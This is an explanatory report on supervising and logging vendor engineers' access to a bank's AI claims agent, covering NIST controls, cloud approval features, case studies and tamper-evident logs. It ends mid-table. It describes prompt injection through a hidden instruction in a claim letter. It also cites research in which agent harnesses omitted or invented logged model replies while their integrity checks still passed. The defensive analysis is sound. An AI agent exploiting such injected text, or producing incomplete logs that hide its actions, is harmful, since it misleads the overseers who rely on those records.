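The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that American federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. Two of its controls apply directly to vendor engineers. MA-4 covers maintenance over a network, and MA-5 covers the people who do the maintenance. NIST counts work over an internal network as "nonlocal", so MA-4 also applies to a forward-deployed engineer who connects to a bank's server from inside the bank's own office.

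Suppose an engineer has to trace a wrong refund. A session built on these controls could run as follows:

1. The engineer files a request that names the refund, the systems she needs, what she plans to do there and how long it will take.
2. A bank employee approves or refuses the request. NIST wants this person to know enough about security and the system to judge the work.
3. The engineer signs in with at least two proofs of identity, using a method that defeats anyone who records the sign-in and replays it. The bank checks her name against its list of authorised maintenance staff.
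4. The bank switches on a role that can read that claim and the related payment for two hours. NIST suggests temporary credentials of this kind for vendors, integrators and consultants.
5. The engineer connects to a gateway, a server that passes her commands to the live system. The gateway holds the live system's password, so she never learns it, and the firewall refuses any connection that goes around the gateway.
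6. The gateway records her commands and screen, and stores the recording where she cannot alter it. A bank employee can watch and cut the connection.
7. After two hours the role expires and the gateway closes the connection. The bank confirms that it has closed.

Some systems check permissions only at sign-in, so an open connection can keep working after the role has expired unless the gateway closes it. If the engineer runs a script, the session recording may show only the script's name, so the gateway should also keep a copy of every file she brings in. An account she created or a program she scheduled during the session will remain after the role expires unless the bank finds and removes it.

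NIST publishes baselines, which are sets of controls for systems of low, moderate or high importance. CSF Tools' reference page *MA-4* shows that none of them includes approval of each session or a check that the connection has closed. Log review appears only in baselines for industrial systems. A bank could therefore follow the strictest general baseline and arguably comply by approving the six engineers once, at the start of the project.

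### What 12,096 account-hours measure

An account-hour is one privileged account switched on for one hour. If the six engineers have standing access for the whole 84-day project, the total is:

6 accounts × 84 days × 24 hours = 12,096 account-hours

If the bank instead approves forty sessions of two hours each, the total is:

40 sessions × 2 hours = 80 account-hours

Just-in-time access removes more than 99 per cent of the exposure. Much of that exposure was of no use to the project, because six people working eight hours a day, five days a week, put in 2,880 hours over twelve weeks and are not at work for about three-quarters of the hours that standing access covers. A periodic review, such as NHS England's three-monthly recheck of outside administrators, can end access that is no longer needed, but it does not reduce the hours of access between reviews.

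The bank can't conclude that harm has become 151 times less likely, because harm isn't equally likely in every hour. Engineers make mistakes while working, and they do the same forty tasks under either arrangement, so the number of accidents will hardly fall. A malicious engineer, or one whose employer or government is pressing her for data, can wait for an approved session and copy a lot of data in two hours.

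The steps listed above help most against stolen passwords. A thief with a password must now either file a request and get a bank employee to approve it, or take over the engineer's laptop during a session she has opened. Taking over the laptop defeats every step, because the approval, the identity check and the role are all genuine. NIST's high baseline partly addresses this by requiring the engineer's machine to be about as well protected as the system it services.

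The count also weights all permissions equally, although two hours as administrator of everything may be more dangerous than a month of reading one claim at a time. It leaves out software, and the data pipeline's service account alone is on for 2,016 hours. Account-hours are useful for comparing two ways of granting the same role, but the bank needs a separate estimate of the damage each role could do.

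### What Microsoft and Google ask their customers to approve

Cloud companies have built parts of this procedure into their support. Microsoft's engineers have no standing access to customers' content by default, according to its *Identity and access management overview*. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, Customer Lockbox adds a step for the customer to approve access.

A Microsoft support engineer who cannot fix a fault with ordinary tools requests more access through a just-in-time service. The service checks what she wants to open, how she signed in and what permissions she needs, and it may refer the request to a Microsoft manager. If she needs to access customer data directly, Microsoft emails the customer's approvers. The request expires if they don't answer within four days, and an approval lasts only for the period stated in it.

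Customer Lockbox does not ask the customer in three situations:

- Microsoft has to act urgently, for instance to restore a service or investigate a security incident.
- An engineer comes across customer data by accident, for instance while capturing network traffic to trace a fault.
- Someone outside Microsoft makes a legal demand for the data.

Microsoft says that emergencies are rare and that most do not require customer data. The exclusion for legal demands matters more to a customer worried about governments, because Lockbox gives no warning when a government makes a legal demand for data.

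Lockbox covered only 42 Azure services in June 2026, according to Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026), and Directions on Microsoft warns that customers who buy Azure support from another firm may be unable to use it. An approver whose role is just-in-time must activate it before the request arrives, or Lockbox will not recognise her as an approver. The log events that Microsoft lists for subscription requests cover only a request's creation, approval, denial and expiry, so a customer needs another source to see what the engineer did after approval.

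Google's equivalent is Access Approval. In a time-sensitive outage, Google may approve its own request, and Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* explains that the log marks such requests as "auto approved". This seems better than Azure's arrangement because the customer can at least see what happened and ask about it, whereas an emergency on Azure produces no Lockbox request. Customers who want to rule out automatic approval can require a signature from a key they manage.

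Google Cloud warns that Access Approval may make support responses dramatically slower, and that its service guarantees do not cover any resulting disruption. It advises customers not to enable the feature on projects that need high availability and rapid support, which arguably include the claims agent.

Neither feature would help the bank with the six engineers, because both apply to the cloud provider's own staff. The engineers work for an AI vendor and sign in with accounts that the bank created, so the bank has to build its own approval step for them. The features probably don't cover a cloud provider's forward-deployed engineers either when they use accounts the customer issued.

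### Microsoft's digital escorts

Approval and recording work best when someone can recognise a dangerous command. For almost a decade, Microsoft's support for the Pentagon relied on supervisors who often could not recognise one.

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft used engineers around the world to maintain its cloud, so it arranged for Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to enter the foreign engineers' commands. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed the arrangement and reported that some of the engineers were in China. The systems held unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

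A session began when an engineer took on a support ticket. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as a firewall update, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system with little inspection. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft staff in China.

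Insight Global advertised the escort job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. It required a security clearance but listed specific technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if someone ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did harm, the escorts would have no idea.

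Erickson also said that escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and that they provided "a recording and a witness". That takes only modest technical skill. But a witness does less to deter engineers whom American courts cannot easily reach. Chinese law also gives officials broad authority to collect data.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", that escorts received specific training, and that automated code reviews added protection. It also cited an internal review called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee rather than the customer examines the request. The statement about direct access may be accurate, but a command has the same effect whoever pastes it. The automated reviews could have caught a malicious script, but Microsoft gave too little detail for an outsider to judge how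 often they would.

Indy Crowley, who took the idea to federal officials for Microsoft, made a better argument when he pointed out that the government already used other companies' products without knowing the nationality of everyone who had written the code. This is a fair point about software that a customer can test before installing, but it is weaker for commands that take effect on a live system as soon as the escort enters them. Crowley also said that hiring Americans to do all the work would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive.

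ProPublica did not identify an attack carried out through an escorted session, and said it was difficult to know whether one had ever happened.

### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

Microsoft said that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted on 28 February 2025. Microsoft explained in several paragraphs, about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel". It did not mention that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, that it had any operations in China, or that staffing companies could employ the escorts.

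The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan. An official who read those paragraphs could reasonably have pictured an American employee still waiting for a background check. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Pentagon, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor", but also said Microsoft should admit it was wrong. The outside assessor was little help to the officials because Microsoft chose and paid it. Microsoft also demonstrated the escort process only to the assessor, not directly to the government.

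The plan was also vague about the escorts' competence, although the official rules on it were already clear. NIST requires escorts to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared. It also requires staff to wipe a system's memory and disconnect its storage before an unscreened person starts work, or to devise alternative controls. Those steps suit a technician who visits a computer room, but a cloud provider cannot disconnect storage while customers are using it. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, includes only the escort rule in its Class C baseline, according to FedRAMP's *Maintenance*. Escorts for cloud services therefore need enough skill to make up for the missing physical protection.

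### The new rules and the missing findings

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025. It had used a similar arrangement for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and ProPublica reports that Microsoft indicated it would stop there too.

In August, Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern and ordered a third-party audit of the escort programme. He also opened an investigation into whether the engineers in China had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about", according to ProPublica. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the results of the audit or the investigation. MeriTalk reports that an earlier two-week review led Hegseth to announce that the use of Chinese nationals on these systems was over, but this policy decision did not settle whether anyone had tampered with the code.

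In September the Pentagon changed its security requirements for cloud companies. ProPublica describes three parts:

- Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the systems.
- Escorts must be qualified in the particular code, system or technology to which they give access.
- Logs must identify the escort and the engineer, with country of origin, and record the commands executed and settings changed.

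The second part closes the loophole that Microsoft's hiring exposed, because a general technical background is no longer enough. It also weakens the financial case for escorting, since an American who understands a system well enough to judge every command could often do the repair herself.

In December 2025, Congress wrote the ban on access from China and other adversarial countries into law (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). That article describes a ban on people based in those countries, but GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on citizens of those countries, which would also cover an engineer with Chinese citizenship living in Seattle.

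The Pentagon revised its requirements again on 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) reads the new version as allowing escorts only for physical visits, such as those by cleaners or delivery workers. Anyone who can run commands or give technical support would need a background investigation of their own. InfusionPoints sells compliance services, so it has some interest in a strict reading. If this reading is right, the Pentagon has largely stopped accepting escorts as a substitute for vetting. Someone still has to supervise vetted engineers, because they also make mistakes and lose passwords.

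### Supervising someone who knows more

The bank has the same problem because it hired the vendor to build an agent its own staff could not build, so few of them can judge the commands an engineer uses to repair it. An employee who watches a session can notice that the engineer has opened a system not listed in the request, looked up an unrelated customer or sent a file out of the bank. She will struggle to judge a 300-line script, especially while the engineer waits for her to approve it.

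If the supervisor needs more time or help, the bank can require a second engineer to read each script before the session. This review works well against mistakes and against a malicious engineer acting alone. If both engineers work for the vendor, it does little when the vendor is pressuring them. The gateway must run the exact file the reviewer read, which it can ensure by comparing fingerprints. A short script might take an hour to review, but a busy colleague may not start until the next day.

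The engineer does not need to enter the live system for planned changes. She can put the change into a package, which bank staff test and install as they would a new version of the model. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) similarly favours automated configuration because its results are predictable and repeatable. Testing may take a day or more. It can miss a deliberate trigger here too, so somebody should still read the package.

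Packages do not help an engineer looking for an unknown fault, because she cannot write the fix until she finds the fault. The bank can give her a read-only session and require any repair to go through a package. She could still copy data, but a watcher with modest technical skills can spot that more easily than a harmful line of code.

The bank can also hire an expert from a second firm to watch the sessions. At an assumed $300 an hour, covering all 80 hours would cost $24,000, which is small compared with the price of six engineers for twelve weeks. The right person is harder to find, because an outsider may know databases well but not the vendor's own software. She would also be one more person who can see customers' records. The expert is probably worth the money for the few sessions that change a payment system or handle records in bulk.

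Automated checks add only seconds of delay. The simplest kind blocks a list of dangerous commands, but an engineer can evade it by putting a blocked command in a script with a harmless name. NIST's stricter option blocks every program except those on an approved list, which can identify each program by its cryptographic hash. This fails if the list includes a general programming tool such as Python, because the engineer can then use it to run any code she writes. The bank should approve individual scripts instead, and accept that the gateway will sometimes block legitimate work.

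The bank can estimate how much working time the project loses to this waiting. If each of the forty sessions leaves one engineer idle for four hours, the project loses 160 hours, or about 6 per cent of the team's working time. The loss will be smaller if engineers have other work to do in the meantime. It could be much larger if only one employee can approve sessions and that employee is on holiday.

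### Emergency access

Suppose the claims agent starts paying every refund twice at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. If the bank has rehearsed stopping the agent without the vendor, the repair can usually wait until an approver wakes up and reads the request.

Some faults need fixing immediately, such as one that is corrupting customer records. For these, the bank can prepare an emergency role that an engineer may use without prior approval. The role should cover only the systems involved in likely emergencies and expire after an hour. Using it should alert on-call staff, who can watch the session and end it. The engineer still goes through the identity check and the gateway, so the bank has a recording to review the next working day.

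The bank should also count how often engineers use the emergency role, because a thief or an impatient engineer can describe almost anything as an emergency. If engineers use it twice a week, the bank probably needs more approvers on call.

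## Audit logs and what telecom incidents show about them

An audit log records who did what in a system and when. The session recordings in the bank's procedure are one example. A log is useful only if the people it covers cannot switch it off or alter it, and if it still exists when someone starts an investigation. Two telephone companies failed to meet these conditions years before AI vendors began sending engineers to customers.

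### The Athens wiretaps

In 2004 and 2005 someone tapped the mobile phones of more than 100 customers of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, senior military officers, activists and journalists. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case, largely from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

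Ericsson supplied Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls. Its system for lawful wiretaps has two parts. A function inside the switch copies a call and sends the copy to the police, and a separate management program lets the operator's staff enter each court order. Each part keeps a list of tapped numbers. A number that is on the switch's list but not the management program's is probably being tapped illegally.

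A software upgrade in early 2003 put the copying function into Vodafone's switches, which could then tap calls. Vodafone had not bought the management program that would normally have recorded the taps. Prevelakis and Spinellis say that a letter from Ericsson mentioned the function. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, Vodafone claimed that it did not know about the function and that Ericsson had never informed its top managers in Greece. Both accounts could be true if only technical staff read the letter.

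The intruders patched 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks in the switch software, adding the equivalent of 6,500 lines of code. Ericsson's switches accept patches while running, so the work interrupted no calls. The new code started taps directly and sent a copy of each call to a prepaid "shadow" phone. The European Court of Human Rights' *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* counts 14 of these phones. The code stayed out of the records in several ways:

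- It kept the tapped numbers in its own area of memory instead of the switch's official list.
- It altered the command that lists active programs, so that technicians would not see the ones doing the tapping.
- It let the intruders add six spaces to a harmless command to turn off both the transaction log and the alarm that should have reported this.
- It probably falsified the checksums, which technicians compare to see whether software has changed. Prevelakis and Spinellis infer this because routine checks found nothing.

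All these records and alarms were on the machine the intruders controlled, so they could defeat every one of them from there.

### How the taps came to light and what evidence disappeared

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their code and accidentally blocked some text messages. The switch reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's staff examined the switch's dumps, which are regular copies of all its programs and data, and found the tapped numbers and the hidden code. Older dumps showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The intruders had falsified what the switch displayed to technicians but had not removed the evidence from these copies.

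Ericsson told Vodafone about the code on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone Greece's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered the code removed because, he later said, "the company had to react immediately". Prevelakis and Spinellis think the removal warned the intruders and took away the police's chance to locate the shadow phones. But their timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March, so the intruders may have been warned before the removal.

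Vodafone also lost records that might have identified them:

| Record | How Vodafone lost it | What it might have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction logs on the switches | It kept them for only five days because billing data needed the space | The installation of the code |
| Access logs on two of three management servers | An upgrade in July 2005 erased them, and there were no backups | Who had signed in |
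| Visitor books at one site | It destroyed them in July 2005, after the usual six months | Who was in the building during the January update |

The visitor books mattered because, according to a state report, the last person to access the switch before the messages failed had a visitor's badge. Vodafone's site was on the campus of Intracom, a Greek company that had written much of Ericsson's switch software. Intracom's own visitor records did not cover its employees' visits to the Vodafone site.

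Logs kept for only five days could not have helped, because Ericsson found the code 212 days after the intruders began installing it. The other two losses happened four months after the discovery, and Vodafone could have prevented them by suspending routine deletion.

### The fines and the suspects

ADAE, the Greek regulator for communications privacy, counted 106 tapped phones and said the system could have handled about 4,000, according to Smith (2006), in *Vodafone's 'tappers' named*. In December 2006 it fined Vodafone €76 million. EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine* attributes the fine to Vodafone's obstructing the investigation and failing to report the software. *Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal* (2006) adds that ADAE faulted Vodafone for not protecting its network. Vodafone called the fine "illegal, unfair and totally groundless" and said the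 investigation was incomplete because it left out Ericsson. The telecoms regulator fined Vodafone a further €19.1 million in October 2007 for breaching privacy rules, according to Belic (2007), in *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*.

It is still unclear who was responsible. Smith reports that ADAE accused five senior Vodafone technicians of installing the software and also implicated an Ericsson technician. A year later Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of inside help and thought the intruders could have worked remotely.

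In February 2015 a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy employee in Athens. The employee had allegedly bought four phones in June 2004, three of which became shadow phones, according to Greek Reporter's *Warrant issued for former US embassy employee on Greek wiretapping scandal* (2015). The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) identifies him as a CIA official. It also quotes an unnamed former American intelligence official as saying that the US National Security Agency (NSA) installed the taps with Greek approval for the Olympic Games and secretly switched them back on afterwards. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director at the time, refused to discuss it. A prosecutor later proposed putting the former employee on trial, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*, but the charges appear to remain unproven.

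Costas Tsalikidis, the Vodafone manager who accepted Ericsson's software, died the day after Koronias ordered the removal. His family found him hanged at home and disputes the official conclusion of suicide. The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadequate investigation into the death of a phone operator employee* (2017) criticises the Greek authorities for leaving contradictions in the medical evidence unresolved. The evidence does not establish whether he had any part in the wiretapping or had discovered it.

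### KPN and the access it could not count

In 2009, the Dutch telecoms company KPN was preparing to let the Chinese manufacturer Huawei manage all the Chinese equipment in its mobile network. KPN asked the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risk, according to Computer Weekly. NL Times' *Huawei was able to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile network KPN* (2021) reports that six Chinese employees of Huawei were working at KPN's head office at the time.

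A confidential 2010 Capgemini report concluded that Huawei's staff could eavesdrop on KPN's mobile numbers and described this ability as "unauthorised, uncontrolled and unlimited". Huawei also knew which numbers the Dutch police and intelligence services were tapping. The newspaper de Volkskrant, which revealed the report in April 2021, also reported that Huawei had accessed the core of the network from China, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Huawei was able to monitor all calls*.

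Huawei denied ever having access to the conversations of the prime minister or anyone else, as Converge Digest's *Dutch report* (2021) notes. KPN acknowledged that the report existed but said it had found no evidence of eavesdropping. It added that no supplier "has" such access or "is capable of" listening to its customers, according to City AM's *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report*. KPN's claims about suppliers are in the present tense, so they do not contradict a finding about 2010.

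KPN's lack of evidence is also hard to interpret because, according to The Conversation's *Huawei's ability to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile users is a wake-up call*, the company had too few records to establish how often Huawei's staff had used their access. Capgemini's report is good evidence that they could have listened to calls, but nobody has published evidence that they did. In Athens, investigators proved that someone had tapped the phones but could not prove who. Both KPN and the Athens operator would have been in a much better position with a complete log stored where the people under suspicion could not change it.

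### Storing logs beyond the vendor's reach

The bank should send each log entry to a separate server as soon as the event happens. Neither the vendor's engineers nor the administrators of the original system should have an account that can change or delete entries there. An intruder who later takes over the original system can then stop new entries but cannot delete those already sent. In Athens, a copy on another server might have preserved a record of the code's installation.

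The collecting server should also alert the bank's staff if entries stop arriving. The Athens intruders could disable the switch's alarm because it was on the switch. Each system can send the server a numbered message every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that the server can detect any that are missing.

In a dispute, the vendor may suspect the bank of altering the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log still requires trust in its operator if the operator runs everything. The bank can reduce the need for that trust by regularly giving the vendor a fingerprint of the whole log. The fingerprint reveals none of the log's contents.

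### A hash chain with three entries

A hash is a fingerprint of the kind the bank uses to check a new version of the model. In a hash chain, a program calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the hash before it, so changing an old entry disrupts all the later ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, also includes the entry's number:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function. In this simplified example, H multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the time and the number of records, and keeps the last four digits. The time 10:02 becomes 1002, and the first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

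| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, engineer reads 1 record | 0 × 37 + 1002 + 1 = 1003 | 1003 |
| 10:05, engineer copies 940 records | 1003 × 37 + 1005 + 940 = 39056 | 9056 |
| 10:09, engineer signs out, 0 records | 9056 × 37 + 1009 + 0 = 336081 | 6081 |

Suppose the engineer changes 940 to 1. The second calculation now gives 8117, which does not match the stored 9056. If she replaces the stored hash with 8117, the third calculation gives 1338 instead of 6081. She could replace that too, and the false chain would then be consistent. The bank can detect this only if someone else holds the original 6081. That copy would also reveal whether she had deleted the last entry, which the bank could not tell from the chain alone because the two remaining entries would still form a valid chain.

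The simple function is easy to fool, since 939 records at 10:06 would give the same hash as 940 at 10:05. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make such matches impractical to find. Some also mix in a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to tamper with keyed chains of ten entries, and the check detected all of them. But the attacker in those tests did not have the key and never deleted entries from the end of a log. An administrator who can read the key could forge valid entries.

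### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects entries only after a program has written them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and usually writes its log. They made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The harness's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

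The same researchers also recorded the traffic between the harness and the model in a second log, kept outside the harness. In a test on 150 records, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. From the second log, the researchers also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

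The bank already has a second source for the most important actions, because its payments service can log every refund request it receives. A program can compare these entries with the agent's log each night, and any refund that appears in only one log needs an explanation. The same program can compare engineers' sign-ins with approved sessions, much as Ericsson's design allowed operators to compare actual taps with court orders.

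### Clocks, retention and reviewers

Comparing logs requires synchronised clocks. In an invented example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a person approves an email at 10:02:11 and the mail system delivers it at 10:02:15. If the mail system's clock ran five seconds slow, the email would appear to have been sent before it was approved. The bank should set all its systems' clocks from the same time source and raise an alarm if one drifts.

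Logs should last longer than it is likely to take to discover an incident and start investigating it. The Athens case suggests keeping them for at least a year. Storage is no longer much of an obstacle. If the claims agent makes 10,000 requests a day, and each request and its answer take up 50 kilobytes together, a year's text comes to about 183 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

As soon as staff suspect an intrusion, they should suspend the deletion of all records, including visitor books and door logs. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend isolating the affected part of the system and working with the police. Staff can disable a stolen account without waiting, because doing so doesn't erase the logs. But before removing malicious code, the bank should copy the machine's memory and disks.

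People are poor at spotting falsified logs. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to read agent records, with three people judging each one. By majority vote, they identified 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the unaltered ones. A program should therefore look for the mismatches, and a person who understands the system should investigate them. In the three-entry example, a reviewer needs the approved request to know that the engineer had permission to read one claim, not copy 940 records. Under a monthly review like NHS England's, such an entry could go unread for weeks, so the bank should check bulk copying the same day.

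### What an AI deployment has to log

Ordinary system logs might show that the claims agent issued a refund, but not that a letter in the claim contained a hidden instruction to issue it. To investigate, the bank needs both the text the model received and the resulting action. The versions recorded with each decision identify the model and its instructions, but the bank also needs to know who last changed them.

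| Event | Details to keep | Who or what can record it independently |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | The full prompt, including retrieved documents, and the answer | A gateway between the agent and the model |
| Tool call | The tool, claim number, amount and recipient | The system that carries out the call |
| Change to standing instructions or filters | The old and new versions, and who wrote, approved and installed the change | The bank's release system |
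| New model version | Its fingerprint and the time it entered service | The bank's installer |
| Read of a weight file | The account, program, file and amount read | The storage system |

Official guidance on agents' logs is still being developed. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao notes that its minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A bank that logged only these fields could see that an agent had requested a refund, but not where the money was meant to go. The security organisation OWASP asks for such details in its December 2025 guidance on agents. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses, but it does not specify which records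 would settle a particular dispute.

Weight files need separate monitoring only in an on-premises installation. The model's server normally reads them in full when it starts, so a read at another time or by another program should trigger an alarm. Someone who copies the weights from memory may not open the files, so the firewall that limits the server's outbound data should also record how much data the server sends. If the installation uses confidential computing, the key-release service should log every key it releases and every request it refuses.

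### Telling an agent's actions from a person's

If an engineer and an agent share an account, the log may not show which of them acted. In another of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail system shows four sent from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log did not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao recommends that the mail system also record which program sent each message.

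The bank's plan already gives the claims agent its own service account. The bank should also block people from signing in with that account and accept its credentials only from the agent's server. An action from any other machine would then point to misuse. An administrator of that server could still act as the agent, so the bank needs to compare the account's activity with the server's sign-in records.

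Even with separate accounts, the log needs a separate field for each party when an agent works on someone's behalf. If a claims handler asks an agent to pay a refund, the log should name the handler who requested it, the agent that paid it and whoever approved the payment. The same applies when a vendor's engineer uses an AI coding agent during a session. Without separate fields, the log would attribute every command the coding agent ran to the engineer, including any she never saw.

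The payments service should record the approval, rather than the agent. Zhao describes a case in which an agent's chat window logged a person's confirmation of an email, but the system that issues permissions had no matching approval. The confirmation shows that someone using that account clicked a button, but not that they approved the email's recipient and attachment. A bank's approval record should therefore include the exact refund amount and destination, although it still cannot show whether the handler understood what she approved.

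### The sensitive data in the logs

These logs would contain much of what the bank is trying to protect. A prompt may include a customer's identity papers, and a tool call may include a password, as the attacker who read Cursor's agent traces found. Keeping everything for a year would create a second copy of the claims database for a thief to steal, along with the agent's credentials.

Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to answer the question. For an attachment, the bank can often store a hash instead of the document. This works less well for short, predictable details such as birth dates. A century has only about 36,500 of them, so a thief could hash them all and find the match. Using a secret key in the calculation prevents this, provided the key is not in the log.

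The bank cannot replace every prompt with a hash, because investigators may need to read the prompts. It can encrypt the text, give the key to a small investigation team and log each use of the key. *aiAuthZ* proposes a way to erase old text without breaking the hash chain. The chain covers a hash of the text and the decision rather than the encrypted text, so the check will still pass if the operator later erases the text and keeps the rest of the entry.

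The bank could then keep the short entries for several years and the full prompts for one year. If someone discovers a hidden instruction after 18 months, the bank can use the short entries to identify the affected refunds, but it can recover the letter that caused them only if the letter is still in the document archive.

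## Removing access when the work ends

When the six engineers leave the bank at the end of week twelve, their accounts, keys and programs remain until someone removes them. A bank can usually remove its own staff's access promptly because its personnel department knows who is leaving. But a vendor's engineer resigns to the vendor, and the bank may only hear about it weeks later, when someone asks why she no longer comes to meetings. Until then, her account looks the same as that of someone on holiday.

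Automatic expiry solves part of the problem, because nobody has to remember to switch off a role that lasts two hours. But several people may know the same password, and one person leaving doesn't prompt anyone to change it. Someone still has to collect laptops and building passes. The claims agent and the pipelines also need their accounts after the engineers have gone, and those accounts may have nobody responsible for them.

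### The radio commands in Maroochy Shire

Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations in 2000. A contractor called Hunter Watertech had installed a small computer at each one, which received commands by radio from a control centre. Vitek Boden, the contractor's site supervisor, resigned on 3 December 1999 after about two years on the project. He asked the shire council for a job, and it turned him down in January.

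Pumps then stopped when they should have run, and alarms failed to reach the control centre. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, reports that Boden drove around the area on at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April 2000, sending commands from his car. A 2001 report carried by Information Security News gives the same figure for attempts, so fewer may have succeeded. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the spill to 26 March and puts the cost at A$176,000 for the council and more than A$500,000 for Hunter Watertech.

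The council suspected faults in the new system and called the contractor back to reinstall it. Nobody logged the radio traffic until Hunter Watertech began doing so in February. Its investigator noticed that false messages carried the number of pumping station 14. He renumbered the real station as 3, so that any message still using 14 had to be false, but the intruder switched to another number.

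On the evening of 23 April, someone using the number 4 disabled the alarms at four stations. Police stopped Boden's car at about 10 pm and found a laptop, a two-way radio and a pumping-station computer set to the same number. Abrams and Weiss call this a chance traffic stop in their overview, but in their fuller account, which follows the criminal case, they write that Boden was already under surveillance.

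A jury convicted him on 30 counts, and he received a two-year sentence. According to the case history at Queensland Judgments, the appeal court set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 but left the sentence unchanged. Abrams and Weiss list his appeal as rejected.

Boden had no account for the council to close. He could still send commands 142 days after he resigned because he had a radio, a pumping-station computer and the contractor's configuration software, and the network accepted commands from a device that used a station's number. If he had already taken the equipment by his last day, Hunter Watertech could have ended his access by counting its stock that day and recovering what was missing. Serial numbers later linked the radio and the computer to the company, so a stock check should have revealed the loss. The council probably knew that Boden had left, since he had asked it for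 work, but nobody acted on this.

### Remote-access software at Discovery Bay

Rambler Gallo was a technician for a company that ran the water treatment plant in Discovery Bay, a California town of about 15,000 people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility*, he installed remote-access software on his own computer and on his employer's network while he worked there. He left in December 2020. In January 2021 he allegedly connected to the plant, uninstalled its main operating and monitoring system and turned off the servers that ran it.

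Gallo pleaded guilty to damaging the plant's computer network, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Man gets home confinement for cyber attack*. In May 2024 a federal court sentenced him to six months of home confinement and 36 months of probation (Local News Matters, *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay's water supply sentenced*, 2024).

His access outlasted his job by two months at most. Uninstalling the remote-access software from the company's network would have ended that access. Disabling his staff account might not have been enough, because such programs often have their own passwords. The company also needed to know the software was there, which it could have learned by comparing the programs on its machines with a list of approved ones.

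### The hour after the dismissals at Opexus

Opexus sells software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. Court documents call it "Company-1", but The Washington Times (2025) identifies it, citing Bloomberg News. Opexus employed twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had both pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. The company dismissed them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025 after discovering Sohaib's conviction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed.

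| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | The company dismisses both brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb tells him that he is still connected |
| 4:56 pm | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
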